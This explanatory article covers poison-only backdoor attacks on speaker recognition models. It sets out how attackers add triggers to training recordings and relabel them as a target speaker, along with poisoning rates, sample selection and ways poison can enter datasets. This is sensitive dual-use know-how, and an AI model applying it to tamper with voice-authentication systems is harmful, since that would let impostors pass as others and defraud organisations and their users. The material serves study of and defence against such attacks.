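# Poison-only backdoor attacks on speaker recognition: how relabelled training recordings plant a trigger

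## What is speaker recognition, and what is a backdoor in it?

Speaker recognition is the task of telling from a recording who is talking. Phones and banks use it to check a customer's identity, and forensic examiners use it to compare voices. Modern systems are neural networks trained on large collections of recordings, each labelled with its speaker. In a poison-only backdoor attack, the attacker changes only these recordings and their labels. The attacker adds a sound or a signal change, called the trigger, to a small share of the recordings and relabels them as one chosen person, the target speaker. A model trained on this collection in the ordinary way recognises normal voices about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but when the trigger is present, it names the target speaker no matter who is talking.

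### Identification and verification

Speaker identification means deciding which of a fixed list of known speakers is talking. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017), in *VoxCeleb*, treat it as ordinary classification, like sorting photographs by the animal in them, with one class per person. A "closed-set" model of this kind has no "none of these" option, so it assigns a name from its list even to a stranger's voice. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, count this as a weakness specific to closed-set identification.

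Speaker verification means deciding whether a recording matches one claimed identity. The answer is yes or no, and the person in question is usually absent from the training data: someone who signs up for telephone banking today was not in a dataset that researchers collected years ago. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers first train a network $f$ that turns a recording into a speaker embedding, a vector placed so that recordings of one voice lie close together. A new user then enrols by supplying a few recordings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the system stores the average of their embeddings:

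$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

When a new recording $x$ arrives, the system computes how similar $f(x)$ is to $v$ and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

To test identification, Nagrani and colleagues held back one video of each of their 1,251 speakers, so the network had trained on every voice in the test. To test verification, they held back every recording of the 40 speakers whose names began with E. An attacker can relabel training recordings as one of the speakers on an identification model's fixed list of possible answers. A verification system has no such list, so whether relabelling still works there is a separate question.

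### Training an identification model

A digital recording is a sequence of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of sound. For most speaker models, software first cuts this sequence into short overlapping windows, commonly 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures how much energy each window holds in each band of frequencies. These measurements, called features, are the model's input. Other models take in the raw waveform and learn their own frequency filters during training.

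The network then has to turn an input of any length into an embedding of fixed length. *X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) describes one way to do this. The first layers process at most 15 windows at a time. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of their outputs over the whole recording, which gives 3,000 numbers whether the speaker talked for three seconds or thirty. A further layer compresses these to the 512 numbers that form the embedding.

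During training the network also has a final layer that gives each known speaker a score. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ speakers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for a recording with label $y$ is $L = -\ln p_y$. It is near zero when the model gives the labelled speaker a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Training changes the network's weights in small steps, over many passes through the data, to reduce the average loss.

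Suppose a model can identify only three speakers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. For one recording of Ana it produces the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for Ana, 0.245 for Ben and 0.090 for Chloe. If the label is "Ana", the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. Further training might raise Ana's score to 4 with the others unchanged, which would raise her probability to 0.94 and reduce the loss to 0.07. If somebody has changed the label to "Chloe", the original scores give a loss of $-\ln 0.090 = 2.41$, about six times as large, and training can reduce it only by raising the probability of "Chloe" for this recording of Ana. The loss depends on the scores and the label $y$ stored in the file, not on who was actually speaking.

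Many recent systems use a stricter version called AAM-softmax. It compares the direction of the embedding with a stored direction for each speaker, and requires the labelled speaker's direction to be the closest match by a set margin, which widens the gaps between similar voices. As before, the label determines which speaker the embedding is trained to match.

Verification systems often begin with this same training. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of raw waveform speaker recognition*, train their network as a closed-set identification model, then remove the final layer and use the rest as an embedding extractor. An engineer can then compare two recordings by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Some groups add a second round of training on pairs of recordings, which pulls embeddings of the same speaker together and pushes those of different speakers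 apart. Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018), in *VoxCeleb2*, did this, but still trained for identification first because it improved the final model.

### The models and datasets that recur

Three networks appear again and again in the backdoor experiments. The x-vector network of Snyder and colleagues, described above, works on spectral features and was the standard design that later ones set out to improve. ECAPA-TDNN, which Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020) built on the x-vector design, also works on spectral features; it combines the outputs of several layers and learns which moments of a recording deserve the most weight for each kind of voice characteristic. RawNet3, the network of Jung and colleagues, takes the raw waveform. ECAPA-TDNN and RawNet3 are about equally good at verification, with equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.89% on the standard VoxCeleb1 test. (The equal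 error rate is the error at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person; lower is better.)

The recordings come mostly from three public collections. LibriSpeech has about 1,000 hours of English read aloud for audiobooks, according to OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page. VoxCeleb1, by Nagrani and colleagues, has 153,516 utterances by 1,251 celebrities, cut from YouTube videos and including the chatter, laughter and echo found in interviews. Its successor, VoxCeleb2, by Chung and colleagues, has 1,128,246 utterances by 6,112 people, or about 2,440 hours.

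Software, not human listeners, labelled the VoxCeleb recordings. It searched YouTube for each celebrity's name plus the word "interview", used face recognition to find the celebrity on screen, and checked that the lip movements matched the sound. Chung and colleagues inspected a large subset of VoxCeleb2 by hand and found very few wrong labels.

The difficulty of speaker identification depends far more on the dataset than on the network. In *GDBACK*, a recent backdoor study, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained all three networks on three-second clips from 251 LibriSpeech speakers, and again on clips of the same length from 251 VoxCeleb1 speakers. Without an attack, the networks identified the right speaker in 98.4% to 99.6% of LibriSpeech tests but only 75.1% to 80.4% of VoxCeleb1 tests. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no sign of tampering on VoxCeleb1, though it would be alarming on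 LibriSpeech.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security. In an ordinary program, a backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows, say, a secret password, while the program works normally for everyone else. In a neural network, it is a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present and leaves other behaviour normal. The rule is spread through the same weights the network uses for its normal task, so there is no separate code to find. A model with a backdoor is called the victim model, and its owner trains it without knowing that the data were poisoned.

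Researchers measure each half of the definition with its own number. Benign accuracy is the share of unaltered test recordings that the model identifies correctly. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains the test recordings $x$ with their true speakers $y$, and $f(x)$ is the speaker the identification model predicts. The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

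$$\text{benign accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

The attack success rate is the share of test recordings from speakers other than the target that the model assigns to the target speaker when the trigger is added. Let $t$ be the target speaker, $g(x)$ the recording $x$ with the trigger added, and $\mathcal{T}_{\neq t}$ the test recordings whose true speaker is not $t$.

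$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_{\neq t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{T}_{\neq t}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(g(x))=t\big]$$

The second formula excludes the target's own recordings because "the target speaker" is the correct answer for them. Even a clean model would name the target there, so including them would count answers that the trigger didn't cause as successful attacks. With 251 speakers and equal numbers of recordings per speaker, this would inflate the attack success rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. With ten speakers, a clean model that ignored the trigger and never made a mistake would have an "attack success rate" of 10%.

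Neither number means much alone. A broken model that answered "target speaker" to every recording would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its low benign accuracy would reveal the fault. Benign accuracy also has to be compared with that of a clean model with the same design and data. In one experiment by Xiong and colleagues, an ECAPA-TDNN trained on poisoned VoxCeleb1 data had an attack success rate of 94.7% and a benign accuracy of 74.2%, against 75.1% for its clean counterpart. An owner who tested that model on normal speech would see a difference of less than one percentage point, well within the variation between network designs.

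### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets them wrong. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker does not need to tamper with training, but has to search for an alteration that exploits a weakness left by honest training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a trigger, more or less freely, and then uses poisoned training data to create a weakness that the trigger will exploit.

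To distinguish a backdoor trigger from an adversarial change, researchers can test the altered recording on a model trained without poisoned data. An adversarial example can fool such a model, whereas a backdoor trigger should have little effect beyond any ordinary distortion it causes. Checking whether the same change works on many recordings is less reliable, because some "universal" adversarial changes also fool a model on many different inputs.

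The two attacks also require different access. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data at the time of use. The attacker needs the first to plant the link and the second to present the trigger. Gu and colleagues argue that even a complete defence against adversarial examples might leave backdoors in place, because neural networks are designed to detect particular properties and treat inputs that have them differently.

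An attacker can also poison training data simply to make the resulting model worse, without creating a backdoor. NIST classes this as an attack on availability, since it aims to stop a system from being useful. These attacks are older than backdoors. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against software that generates signatures for computer worms in 2006, and against spam filters in 2008. But a model that performs badly on normal inputs is likely to fail its owner's first test and never go into service. A backdoored model passes that test because the test recordings do not contain the trigger.

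### From images to voices

Backdoor poisoning began with images. Gu and colleagues added a bright pixel or a small pattern to the corner of some training images in a standard set of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of those images. In the single-pixel version, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The backdoored model's error on normal images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean model's, and it failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of the triggered images. They also attacked a model that classified street signs, using triggers that included a yellow square the size of a sticky note. The model classified more than 90% of the stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. They also tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a real sticky note on it.

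However, Gu and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker, a company or person to whom the user had outsourced all of the training. They planted the backdoor by poisoning data, but in some runs they also had to adjust the training settings before it worked. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker, who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data and could only add a few examples. On face recognition, about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%. In one demonstration the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and different people who wore them could pass as the target.

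Face recognition and speaker recognition use similar lists of identities and similar embeddings, so it was natural to extend backdoor attacks from faces to voices. Zhai and colleagues did this in 2020. They chose the harder case, verification, where the attacker does not know who will enrol and so cannot attach the trigger to that person's label.

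## What can an attacker do who controls only training data?

Most later studies turned to the easier case, closed-set identification, where the model's list of possible answers includes the target speaker. They largely share one threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want. For a poison-only attack it runs as follows:

- The attacker can change some of the training recordings and their labels before training begins. Later they can submit a recording that contains the trigger, as any user could. They cannot change the network, the loss function or the training procedure.
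- The attacker knows the trigger, the target speaker's label and whatever part of the data they can reach. They do not know the network's design or its weights.
- The attacker wants the backdoor to work and the model's normal accuracy to hold. They also want nobody to notice the altered recordings.

Xiong and colleagues add that the trigger should still work after noise, echo or playback through a loudspeaker.

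*Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose trigger is a change in the speed of speech. In its example, an outsider whom a company's system does not recognise changes the speed of their own recording and passes as an employee. The experiments match this example only loosely, because they use closed-set classifiers, which cannot reject anyone.

### How much of the data can the attacker reach?

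Research groups that use the term "poison-only" agree that the attacker does not touch the model, but they differ widely on how much of the data the attacker can access. Zhai and colleagues give the attacker the whole training set and let them add, remove or modify any recording. No attacker could have more access to the data, although Zhai and colleagues call this the most restrictive setting for a backdoor attacker, which is fair as regards the model. Their method needs the full training set because it sorts all the training speakers into groups of similar voices and gives each group its own trigger.

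The attacker in *Speed Master* and in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2023) alters only a small fraction of the data. PaddingBack's trigger is a very short stretch of padding at the end of a recording. In both papers the fraction is a random sample of the whole set, so the attacker needs access to recordings from many speakers. VoxCeleb1 has an average of 123 recordings per speaker. At the 5% poisoning rate that Xiong and colleagues used, the chance that a speaker with that many recordings has none altered is $0.95^{123}$, or about 0.2%. At the 0.6% that *Speed Master* mostly used, it is 48%. A volunteer who gave a few hundred recordings to the collection could not poison it in this way, but the person who maintains it could.

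An attacker does not need access to every speaker's recordings. In the single-target experiment on VoxCeleb2 in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can alter the recordings of only 250 of the 5,994 speakers. The attacker adds a clicking sound to 20% of their segments and relabels those segments, 1,062 in total, or 0.85% of the training data. The model still named the target in 97.5% of attempts.

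Two other attacks require even less access. In *FlowMur* (2023), the attacker has only recordings from the target class and makes up for the rest with a separate dataset and their own practice model. In *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an attack on speaker verification, the attacker has no access to the victim's existing data, but publishes a poisoned dataset or model and waits for a company to download it.

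### Outsourced training involves a stronger attacker

*PaddingBack* and *Speed Master* both motivate the attack with companies that pay an outside service to train their models. In *Speed Master*, the customer tests the finished model on their own recordings and accepts it if it does well. *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also mentions outsourced training and ready-made models, but in its threat model the attacker can manipulate only the data they supply.

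*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes three cases in which the attacker has increasing control. If the victim downloads a poisoned dataset, the attacker controls only the data, and the victim can inspect it, clean it and choose how to train. If the victim sends data to an outside platform for training, the platform can change both the data and the training schedule, but it cannot easily change the network's structure because the victim would notice. If the victim takes a finished model from someone else, the attacker could have changed everything except how the victim processes new inputs.

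An attack that requires control of only the training data also works for someone who controls more, so companies that outsource training have reason to worry about it. But they need different defences from companies that train their own models, which can look for recordings whose label doesn't match the voice. A company that outsources may send out a clean dataset and never see the poisoned copy, so it can examine only the model it gets back. A dishonest trainer may also have used methods that no poison-only experiment has tested.

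### Why the attacker does not need the weights

Finding an adversarial example usually takes the model's weights, many trial queries or a similar model to practise on. A poison-only attacker leaves the work to the victim. Let $S$ be the recordings the attacker alters and $R$ the rest of the training set. As before, $g(x)$ is the recording $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ is the target speaker. Write $L_\theta(x, y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a recording $x$ with label $y$. Ordinary training then looks for the weights that minimise

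$$\sum_{(x,y)\in R} L_\theta(x, y) \;+\; \sum_{x\in S} L_\theta(g(x), t)$$

The victim's software minimises one loss summed over all the training files, and the victim has no reason to split that sum into its clean and poisoned parts. The software therefore trains the model for the attacker's goal as well as the normal task, whichever network and settings the victim has chosen.

Kamel and colleagues describe poisoning in general as a harder, two-level problem, in which the attacker searches for the poisoned data that will produce the model most useful to the attacker after training. Solving it exactly would require predicting how the victim's training will go. The attackers in *PaddingBack*, *Speed Master* and *GDBACK* instead fix a trigger in advance and rely on the model to learn it during training. The attackers in *FlowMur* and *MASTERKEY* do some of the search by tuning the trigger on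 a substitute model.

Cai and colleagues call their setting "fully black-box", meaning the attacker knows nothing about the model or how the victim trains it. The attacker still needs to know a lot about the data.

### What the attacker still needs

The target speaker must be one of the people the model can identify. Fortier and colleagues call this a limitation of all targeted attacks on speaker recognition, because the attacker must know the set of target speakers beforehand. This is a serious obstacle in practice. The people in the public collections are mostly celebrities and audiobook readers, few of whom would have access to a company's offices. A company that wants to identify its own staff has to train on recordings of them, which it is unlikely to publish. The data that is easiest to poison therefore seldom contains anyone worth impersonating. An attacker could still hope that a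 company will build a verification system on the public data, but could not know in advance who its users would be.

The attacker also needs control over labels. The *Speed Master* attack performs poorly when the altered recordings keep their true labels, and Xiong and colleagues leave that version of their own attack to future research. However, according to Kamel and colleagues, an audit can often find the mismatch between a recording and its false label.

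Finally, the trigger has to survive the victim's preprocessing, which commonly cuts recordings into short clips of equal length. Suppose the victim takes one three-second clip from a random place in a ten-second recording. If the trigger is 37.5 milliseconds of padding at the very end, as in *PaddingBack*, only about 0.5% of such clips will contain any of it. A 220-millisecond click at a random position, like those of Fortier and colleagues, will fall entirely within the clip about 28% of the time. They chose random positions because an outside attacker does not control how the victim cuts the audio. A change to the whole recording, such as a different speed, will be in every clip.

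*PaddingBack* succeeded on more than 98% of triggered recordings in its original experiments, but on only 26% to 83% when Xiong and colleagues repeated it with three-second clips. Cropping may help explain the drop, but they also used half the poisoning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Resampling can remove a trigger. A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so audio at the usual 16,000 samples per second holds nothing above 8,000 hertz. An ultrasonic trigger lies above the limit of human hearing, about 20,000 hertz, and therefore needs a much higher rate. Ye and colleagues note in *Speed Master* that the ultrasonic attack they used for comparison required 44,100 samples per second. A victim who converts every file to the usual rate will delete that trigger without knowing it was there.

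Many engineers also augment their data by adding altered copies of recordings to make the model more robust. Fortier and colleagues trained their victim model with added background noise and simulated room echo, and the clicks still triggered the backdoor. They point out that their noise collection did not contain these clicks. Augmentation that resembled the trigger could hinder the attacker more. If the victim routinely changed the speed of recordings and kept the correct labels, for example, many training examples would contradict a speed-based backdoor.

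### How poisoned speech could enter a dataset

A commercial supplier fits the threat model best, because it delivers the recordings and the labels together. Guo and colleagues explain that a voice-authentication company might want outside data because its system has to work for customers of different ages and accents, and its own recordings may not cover them all. An attacker could offer a dataset that covers the missing groups. Some open audio datasets are also explicitly meant for commercial use.

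Crowdsourcing gives an attacker less control. *Mithridates* (2023), a study of how to audit training pipelines for backdoors, points to the risk of sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many contributors. If the dataset takes its speaker labels from user accounts, the attacker could upload any voice under their own accounts but not under anyone else's. Moderation also makes it harder to corrupt a large share of the data, and the effort required rises roughly in proportion to the amount corrupted.

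Someone who uploads a web video controls its sound but usually not its label. An attacker would have to defeat VoxCeleb's automatic checks of the face and the lip movements to get another person's voice into the dataset under a celebrity's name.

The best evidence that outsiders can poison a public dataset comes from images. Many large image datasets are lists of labelled web addresses, and each user downloads the files separately. Some of these addresses are on domains that have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that anyone could buy such domains and serve different files from them. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled part of each of ten datasets, with shares ranging from at least 0.02% to at least 0.79%. Three of the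 ten were collections of celebrity faces labelled by name.

In this attack, the attacker cannot change the labels, because they are in the published list. Dirty-label poisoning is still possible, because the attacker can replace the file that a label refers to. If the list says that an address holds a recording of Ana, and the new owner of the domain puts a triggered recording of Ben there, the victim gets a triggered recording of Ben labelled "Ana". However, only files already listed under the target's name would be useful, and these would be a small part of the 0.79%. None of the ten datasets contained speech. VoxCeleb's videos are on YouTube, whose domain is unlikely to lapse.

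Carlini and colleagues also proposed a defence, which six of the ten datasets adopted. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and the user checks the downloaded file against it. This can detect changes made after the maintainer computed the hash, but it offers no protection if an attacker had already poisoned the recording.

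### Has it happened?

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry about access to their systems. 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders could both access the training data and submit inputs to the model, as a backdoor attacker must. The survey covered AI of all kinds, so the figures may differ for speech systems.

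These numbers leave out data that an attacker poisons before the company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public sources, but 10% got more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind backdoor research hold in some companies, but that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. In 20 of 32 earlier backdoor papers, the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Much of the speech research poisons 5% or less, although Zhai and colleagues used 15%.

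As of late 2026, no one has publicly reported the use of poisoned training data against a voice system in service. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset of any kind. Kamel and colleagues, who searched the research literature up to March 2026, describe three real frauds, all using imitation voices. In 2019, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and obtained €220,000 from a British energy company. A similar fraud in 2020 took about $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

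The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and its owner might never find out. But most criminals have little reason to poison training data. Kamel and colleagues note that poisoning generally requires an insider or a compromised data source, whereas cloning a voice now takes only seconds of recorded speech. A backdoor would mainly suit someone who already had access to the data, such as a dishonest employee of a data supplier, and who wanted a method that works for any speaker, without a recording of the target at the time of the attack.

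## How is the poisoned training set put together?

A dishonest employee of a data supplier would start from an ordinary labelled collection and change a small part of it. Write the collection as $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$, where $x_i$ is a recording and $y_i$ is the name of its speaker. As before, $g$ is the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ is the target speaker. Xiong and colleagues build their poisoned set in four operations:

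1. Choose a subset $S$ of the recordings in $D$.
2. Add the trigger to each recording in $S$, which turns $x$ into $g(x)$.
3. Replace the label of each altered recording with $t$.
4. Merge the altered recordings with the ones left alone.

The victim then trains on

$$D' = (D \setminus S) \;\cup\; \{(g(x), t) : (x, y) \in S\}$$

where $D \setminus S$ means $D$ without $S$. If Ana is the target, Ben's altered recordings now carry her name. Ye and colleagues put the training set for *PaddingBack* together in the same way.

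Several other attacks differ only in the third operation, relabelling. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, call the version with a single target "all-to-one". In an "all-to-all" attack, the new label depends on the old one. For example, the attacker might give each recording the label of the next class in the list. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the true label in place.

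### Replacing recordings or adding copies

In the construction above, each altered recording takes the place of its original. An attacker could instead keep all the originals and add altered copies, so that the victim trains on

$$D'_{\text{add}} = D \;\cup\; \{(g(x), t) : (x, y) \in S\}$$

An attacker who alters $n$ items from a training set of $N$ can replace the originals, which gives a poisoning rate of $n/N$, or add the altered copies to the set, which gives $n/(N+n)$. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on image models that adds the copies, but it reports $n/N$, which it calls the mixing ratio. A mixing ratio of 5% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 4.8%, and one of 15% to a rate of 13.0%. The difference is too small to matter at the low rates of most speech experiments.

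Addition and replacement differ more in which recordings the model is trained on. Addition keeps the unaltered original of every altered recording. The model is therefore trained on the same sentence from Ben once without the trigger, labelled "Ben", and once with it, labelled "Ana", and the trigger is the only difference between the two recordings. Replacement removes the original, though most of Ben's other recordings stay in the training set under his own name.

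It is unclear whether inserting poisoned recordings into the training set makes a backdoor in a speaker model stronger than replacing clean recordings with them. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, compared the two methods in an attack whose trigger is the attacker's own voice. On TIMIT, a 630-speaker dataset, inserting a fixed set of the attacker's recordings gave an attack success rate of 92.0%, against 17.1% for replacement. But this attacker controls the whole training process, and the insertion version also adds a term to the loss that trains the model to treat the attacker's voice as more similar to other speakers' voices. That term may explain much of the gap, and a poison-only attacker could not add it.

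Xia and colleagues' loss formula has a similar problem. It averages the loss separately over the clean and poisoned images and then adds the two averages, so a few hundred poisoned images would count as much as 50,000 clean ones. No victim would weight the images this way by accident. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, a follow-up by the same group (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023), writes the loss as one average over the merged set, as in ordinary training.

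### A poisoning rate needs a base

By default, Xiong and colleagues poison 5% of the whole training set and Ye and colleagues poison 10%. Other groups use "poisoning rate" for quite different quantities. Fortier and colleagues' 20% rate applies only to their 250 chosen speakers. As a share of the full set, it is about a sixth of Xiong and colleagues' 5%.

Guo and colleagues measure the poisoning rate by time, so a rate of 15% means they inject 15 seconds of backdoor audio for every 100 seconds of a speaker's audio. They also report a "poisoned speaker rate", the share of speakers whose audio contains any poison. If every speaker had the same amount of audio and an attacker poisoned 15% of the audio of half the speakers, 7.5% of all the audio would be poisoned. Guo and colleagues use the poisoned data only to fine-tune models that somebody else has already trained, so their percentages leave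 out the clean speech those models first learned from.

Zhao and colleagues measure their poisoning rate in training batches, the small groups of recordings that the software processes together. The rate is the share of batches into which they put the attacker's voice, not the share of recordings or seconds of audio. Comparing such rates across papers without converting them can be badly misleading.

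### The target's class grows much faster than the rate suggests

Even when the base of a poisoning rate is clear, it can be hard to tell from the rate how much the attack changes the target speaker's part of the training set. Suppose a training set has 250 speakers with 100 recordings each, and the attacker replaces a random 5% of the 25,000 recordings, or 1,250. On average, five of these are already the target's. The attacker relabels the other 1,245 as the target's, so the target's class grows from 100 recordings to about 1,345, while every other speaker loses about five. At a rate of 0.6%, the attacker alters 150 recordings and the target's class still grows to about 249.

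In general, with $K$ speakers who have equal numbers of recordings and a poisoning rate $\rho$, random replacement multiplies the size of the target's class by

$$1 + \rho\,(K - 1)$$

A poisoning rate that looks modest in image research can greatly distort a speaker dataset, because the growth of the target's class depends as much on the number of speakers as on the rate. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes often used in backdoor research, a rate of 1% enlarges the target class by only 9%. The same rate would make the target's class 3.5 times as large with the 251 speakers of Xiong and colleagues, and about 61 times as large with the 5,994 speakers of VoxCeleb2's training collection.

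Fortier and colleagues give counts for VoxCeleb2, so the same calculation can be done on real data. Their training set has 124,459 segments from 5,994 speakers, or about 21 per speaker. In the single-target attack, they relabel 1,062 segments as the target. If the target started with an average number, its class grows about fiftyfold, to roughly 1,083 segments. The poisoned segments make up only 0.85% of the training set but about 98% of the target's class, and each is another person's voice with a click added.

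Anyone who counts the recordings under each name should notice such a surplus. Xiong and colleagues found no sign that it makes the model name the target too often on normal speech, even though that label appears so frequently in training. Their backdoored ECAPA-TDNN named the target for only 0.2% of 1,000 unaltered recordings of other people.

The false labels allow the class to grow. A clean-label attacker who altered only the target's own could poison at most 100 of the 25,000 recordings in the example, or 0.4%. For an average speaker in Fortier and colleagues' training set, the maximum would be 21 segments, less than 0.02% of the data.

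### Which speakers, and how many targets?

Attackers usually pick the recordings to alter at random from the whole training set, so a few already belong to the target speaker. These get the trigger but keep their true label. They make up about 0.4% of the altered recordings when there are 251 speakers, which hardly matters, but would be about a tenth with ten classes. Zhu and colleagues exclude the target class in their image experiments and take the same share from every other class to keep the altered images varied.

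Fortier and colleagues restrict the selection to a group of 250 speakers, one of whom is the target. They also leave the target's own segments alone, while each of the other 249 speakers loses about four of their 21 segments.

Fortier and colleagues also planted several backdoors in one model, giving each target its own clicking sound and its own separate group of source speakers. The attack success rate was 97.5% for a single target but averaged 83.7%, 72.3% and 75.4% for five, ten and twenty targets, even though each target still received about 1,000 poisoned segments. With 50 targets the average fell to 66.0%, but they had also reduced the groups to 100 speakers, which left only about 414 poisoned segments per target. This further drop could therefore come from having more targets, less poison for each, or both.

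In the 50-target test, the model named the target of a different click only 0.29% of the time. Success rates varied by click, from 50.3% to 93.2%. Planting 50 backdoors required poisoning 16.6% of the training data but lowered benign accuracy by only about one percentage point.

*Pmeta-TLA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, also uses several target labels in one poisoned set, typically with an equal number of poisoned recordings for each attacked class. An all-to-all attack makes every class a target. Each class loses about as many items as it gains, so the class sizes stay roughly the same. However, the model has much more to learn, because the same trigger must lead to a different answer for each original class. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a small patch on 0.216% of the images, chosen at random, gave an attack success rate of 62.6% with one target and 0.9% in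 the all-to-all version.

An attacker with a single target must also decide whom to impersonate. For speaker models, the choice seems to matter little if the poisoning rate is high enough. Xiong and colleagues repeated their attack on LibriSpeech at a 5% poisoning rate with five different target speakers, and the success rate stayed between 95.6% and 99.7%. But five speakers are a small sample, and they all came from one collection of clear, read speech.

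### Does it matter which recordings the attacker alters?

Random selection treats every recording as equally useful to the attacker. Xia and colleagues doubted this because of earlier research on ordinary training. A network learns some examples early and retains them, but it learns and forgets others several times, and these seem to influence its decisions more. To test whether this also held for poisoned examples, they counted how often a model learned to assign each poisoned CIFAR-10 image to the target class and then stopped doing so. The model never forgot 66.1% of the poisoned images, forgot 17.0% once, and forgot 16.9% at least twice.

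They then removed some of the poisoned images and retrained the model. Removing images at random weakened the backdoor from the start, but they could remove up to 40% of the poisoned set with almost no effect on the attack if they chose images the model had never forgotten. Much of a randomly chosen poisoned set therefore seems to contribute very little to the backdoor.

Their selection method repeatedly trains a practice model and replaces the least useful poisoned images with new ones. In the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the victim's network and training settings, it needed fewer poisoned images than random selection for the same attack success rate: 25% to 53% fewer on CIFAR-10, and 26% to 32% fewer on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. A poison-only attacker would not know these details, and when the practice model differed from the victim model,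 the reduction ranged from 9% to 59% across the two datasets.

These savings look more impressive than the gain in success for a fixed number of images, which was only two to five percentage points in the white-box tests on CIFAR-10. This is because once an attack succeeds nearly every time, its success rate rises very slowly with more poison, so random selection needs many extra images to make up even a small difference.

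The advantage of Xia and colleagues' method came from the individual images it chose. They first suspected that it worked by choosing images from classes that resemble the target, and it did pick many cars when the target was "truck". But a random selection with the same mix of classes did no better than an ordinary random one, with average success rates of 95.8% and 95.7%. If this carried over to speech, taking recordings from speakers who sound like the target would not be enough to make the attack more efficient.

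In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, however, the benefit of selection depended on the number of poisoned images, and was largest when the backdoor was only just beginning to work. They compared their own selection method with Xia and colleagues' method and random choice, using a small patch as the trigger. With 27 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images poisoned, all three had success rates below 1%. With 108, random choice reached 62.6%, Xia and colleagues' method 64.7% and the new method 76.4%. With 432, the three were within 2.5 percentage points of each other.

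However, in *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached 81.2% on the same dataset, also with a patch as the trigger, using only 20 randomly chosen images, fewer than in the experiment where every method had failed. The two groups used different networks, and other details of the triggers and training may have differed too. The gap between these two random selections is far larger than any gain from choosing images well.

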